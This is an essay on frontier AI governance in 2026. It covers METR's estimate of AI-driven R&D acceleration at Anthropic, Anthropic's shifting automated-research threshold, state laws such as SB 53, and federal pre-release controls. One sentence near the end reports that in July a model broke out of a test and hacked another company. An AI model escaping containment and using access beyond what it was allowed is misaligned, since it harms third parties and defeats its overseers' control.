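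The result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a rate of 1.3 or three times the earlier one would not have surprised them. METR's main calculation, from a composite of many tests, gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable assumptions about how hard the tests were gave 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the increase in October to AI.

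Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers move faster, which is plausible. If a regulator had its own right of access, it could accept that reason and the public would not have to rely on a single evaluator's word.

The investigation also exposed a difference between two versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had accelerated its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic added in the private version that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was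 low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### The threshold of November 2026

Under Anthropic's policy, a company crosses the threshold for automated research if AI could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The second test requires that the company observe or expect progress at twice the previous rate, and that automation plausibly explain much of the increase. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. For example, if better algorithms and more computing power previously multiplied a model's effective scale by 9 each year, they would now have to multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

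Anthropic clarified this definition in April and revised it in July. Since July, the threshold does not apply if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes, even if progress would be far slower without AI. The revision counts as a loosening because it makes the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic said the threshold was meant to capture the start of rapid self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize".

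In early November Anthropic wrote in its investor prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argued from METR's findings that the company already had. Cotra works at METR but took no part in METR's assessment. On 9 November Anthropic said in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though its assessment was uncertain. The next day it amended the prospectus to say that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

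These statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. The difference matters because Anthropic must obtain outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. The company could argue that it has met the threshold without yet having such a model. The promises to delay also depend on competitors, so the announcement did not automatically trigger a pause.

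The clearest statement appeared in a prospectus, where American securities law already penalises companies for misleading investors. The wording may have changed since August because of new evidence, but Anthropic also had more to lose from an understatement in a prospectus than in a voluntary report.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next leading model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that the pause applied to general release, so it did not necessarily stop the company from using the models itself.

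The current policy allowed this delay but is not known to have required it, so the delay is evidence that a company may do more than its policy requires. However, the hacking incidents in July and the prospect of a formal EU investigation also gave Anthropic reasons to be cautious.

### Three kinds of legal duty

A law can require a developer to publish a safety framework, to follow it, or to meet a minimum standard whatever the framework contains. Suppose a developer's framework requires a named officer to approve every release. If the developer keeps the framework secret, it breaks a duty to publish. If it releases a model without the officer's approval, it breaks a duty to follow the framework. If the officer approves a model that is too dangerous under the law's test, the developer breaks only a duty to meet a minimum standard.

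California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes the first two duties on developers of the most advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must explain in their frameworks how they set thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside evaluators and manage risks from models they use internally, but the law does not set a limit on acceptable risk. They must publish any material change to a framework, with reasons, within 30 days. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue.

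New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 set a minimum standard by banning the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators then rewrote the act along the lines of California's law and dropped the ban.

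Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The EU comes closest to a minimum standard, because its AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks whatever they promise in their frameworks.

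Companies have responded by splitting their commitments between documents. Anthropic says in a footnote to its policy that it addresses SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that aligns its practices with California's law and the EU code. It kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

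This separation lets a company experiment with ambitious voluntary promises without risking a fine each time it falls short. It also means that the document most people read may not be the one the law requires the company to follow. Even in the voluntary document, though, SB 53 forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

### Whether the law rewards vague promises

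Critics argue that laws holding a company to its own commitments penalize companies for being precise. If one developer promises to test its models every 90 days and does so on day 93, it may have broken the law. Another that promises to test "regularly" and does so every 200 days probably hasn't, although it is less careful. A prudent lawyer would therefore advise both to write "regularly".

thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that even precise words would hold. He expects a developer to modify its threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects developers to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds miss, so the texts may predict conduct poorly in both directions.

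Anthropic's revisions only partly support the critics. The company extended its testing deadline, which fits their prediction, but it did so in October 2024, before any of these laws existed. It rewrote its framework in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it had already moved its duties under that law to another document. Commercial pressure and the difficulty of measuring AI capabilities can lead to vague wording even without such laws.

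Earlier codes offer better support. Platforms dropped precise commitments on fact-checking as audits of the disinformation code approached. YouTube's auditor judged the platform's handling of hate speech notices against a deadline that YouTube had set itself. Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, chose their own targets and improved no faster than non-members.

Defenders reply that publication, audits and incident reports discourage vague wording. Once frameworks are public, researchers can grade them and journalists can ask why one company promises less than another. An auditor may refuse to confirm compliance with a promise with no clear meaning. Companies must also report serious incidents within days, however loosely they worded their frameworks.

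Publication can also encourage precise goals. Anthropic's policy requires a public roadmap of safety goals, which the company describes as "not hard commitments". One goal was to build a system that could find weaknesses in its classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met that goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, though the company judged its own success. Anthropic may have been willing to set such an exact, measurable goal because missing it carried no legal penalty.

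Each part of the reply has a weak point. Reviewers criticised the first disinformation code from 2018, but its signatories rewrote it only when the DSA was on the way, so publicity alone achieved little. DSA auditors could withhold opinions in difficult cases, and X could replace the auditor that had criticised it. California's definition of a critical incident mostly covers death, injury or catastrophic harm, so it might not include a model that breaks out of a test and hacks another company without hurting anyone, as happened in July.

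The earlier codes that support the defenders' case had a regulator willing to object to the text. IAB Europe removed a loophole from its consent framework under pressure from data protection authorities. Australia's eSafety Commissioner rejected two weak drafts and wrote binding standards instead. SB 53 requires a framework to address certain topics, which rules out an empty document, but it gives no official the power to reject one for being too vague. Illinois's audits will be most useful if auditors must also say whether a company's promises are specific enough to test. An auditor who only compares the company's conduct with its own text would repeat the problem at YouTube.

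### Federal control before release

The US government has found a way to influence releases without relying on developers' safety frameworks. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would let the government examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

That same month, officials went beyond requests when the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by Lawfare, which covers law and national security, argues that these actions amount to a licensing system in practice.

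This route is faster than anything under the state laws and doesn't depend on how a company worded its promises. A developer could follow its framework exactly and still have to withdraw a model, or neglect its framework and face no federal objection. The threat gives companies good reason to cooperate with officials, but little reason to write a stricter framework unless officials take it into account. Outsiders can't tell whether they do. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), published by The Information, reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the arrangement.
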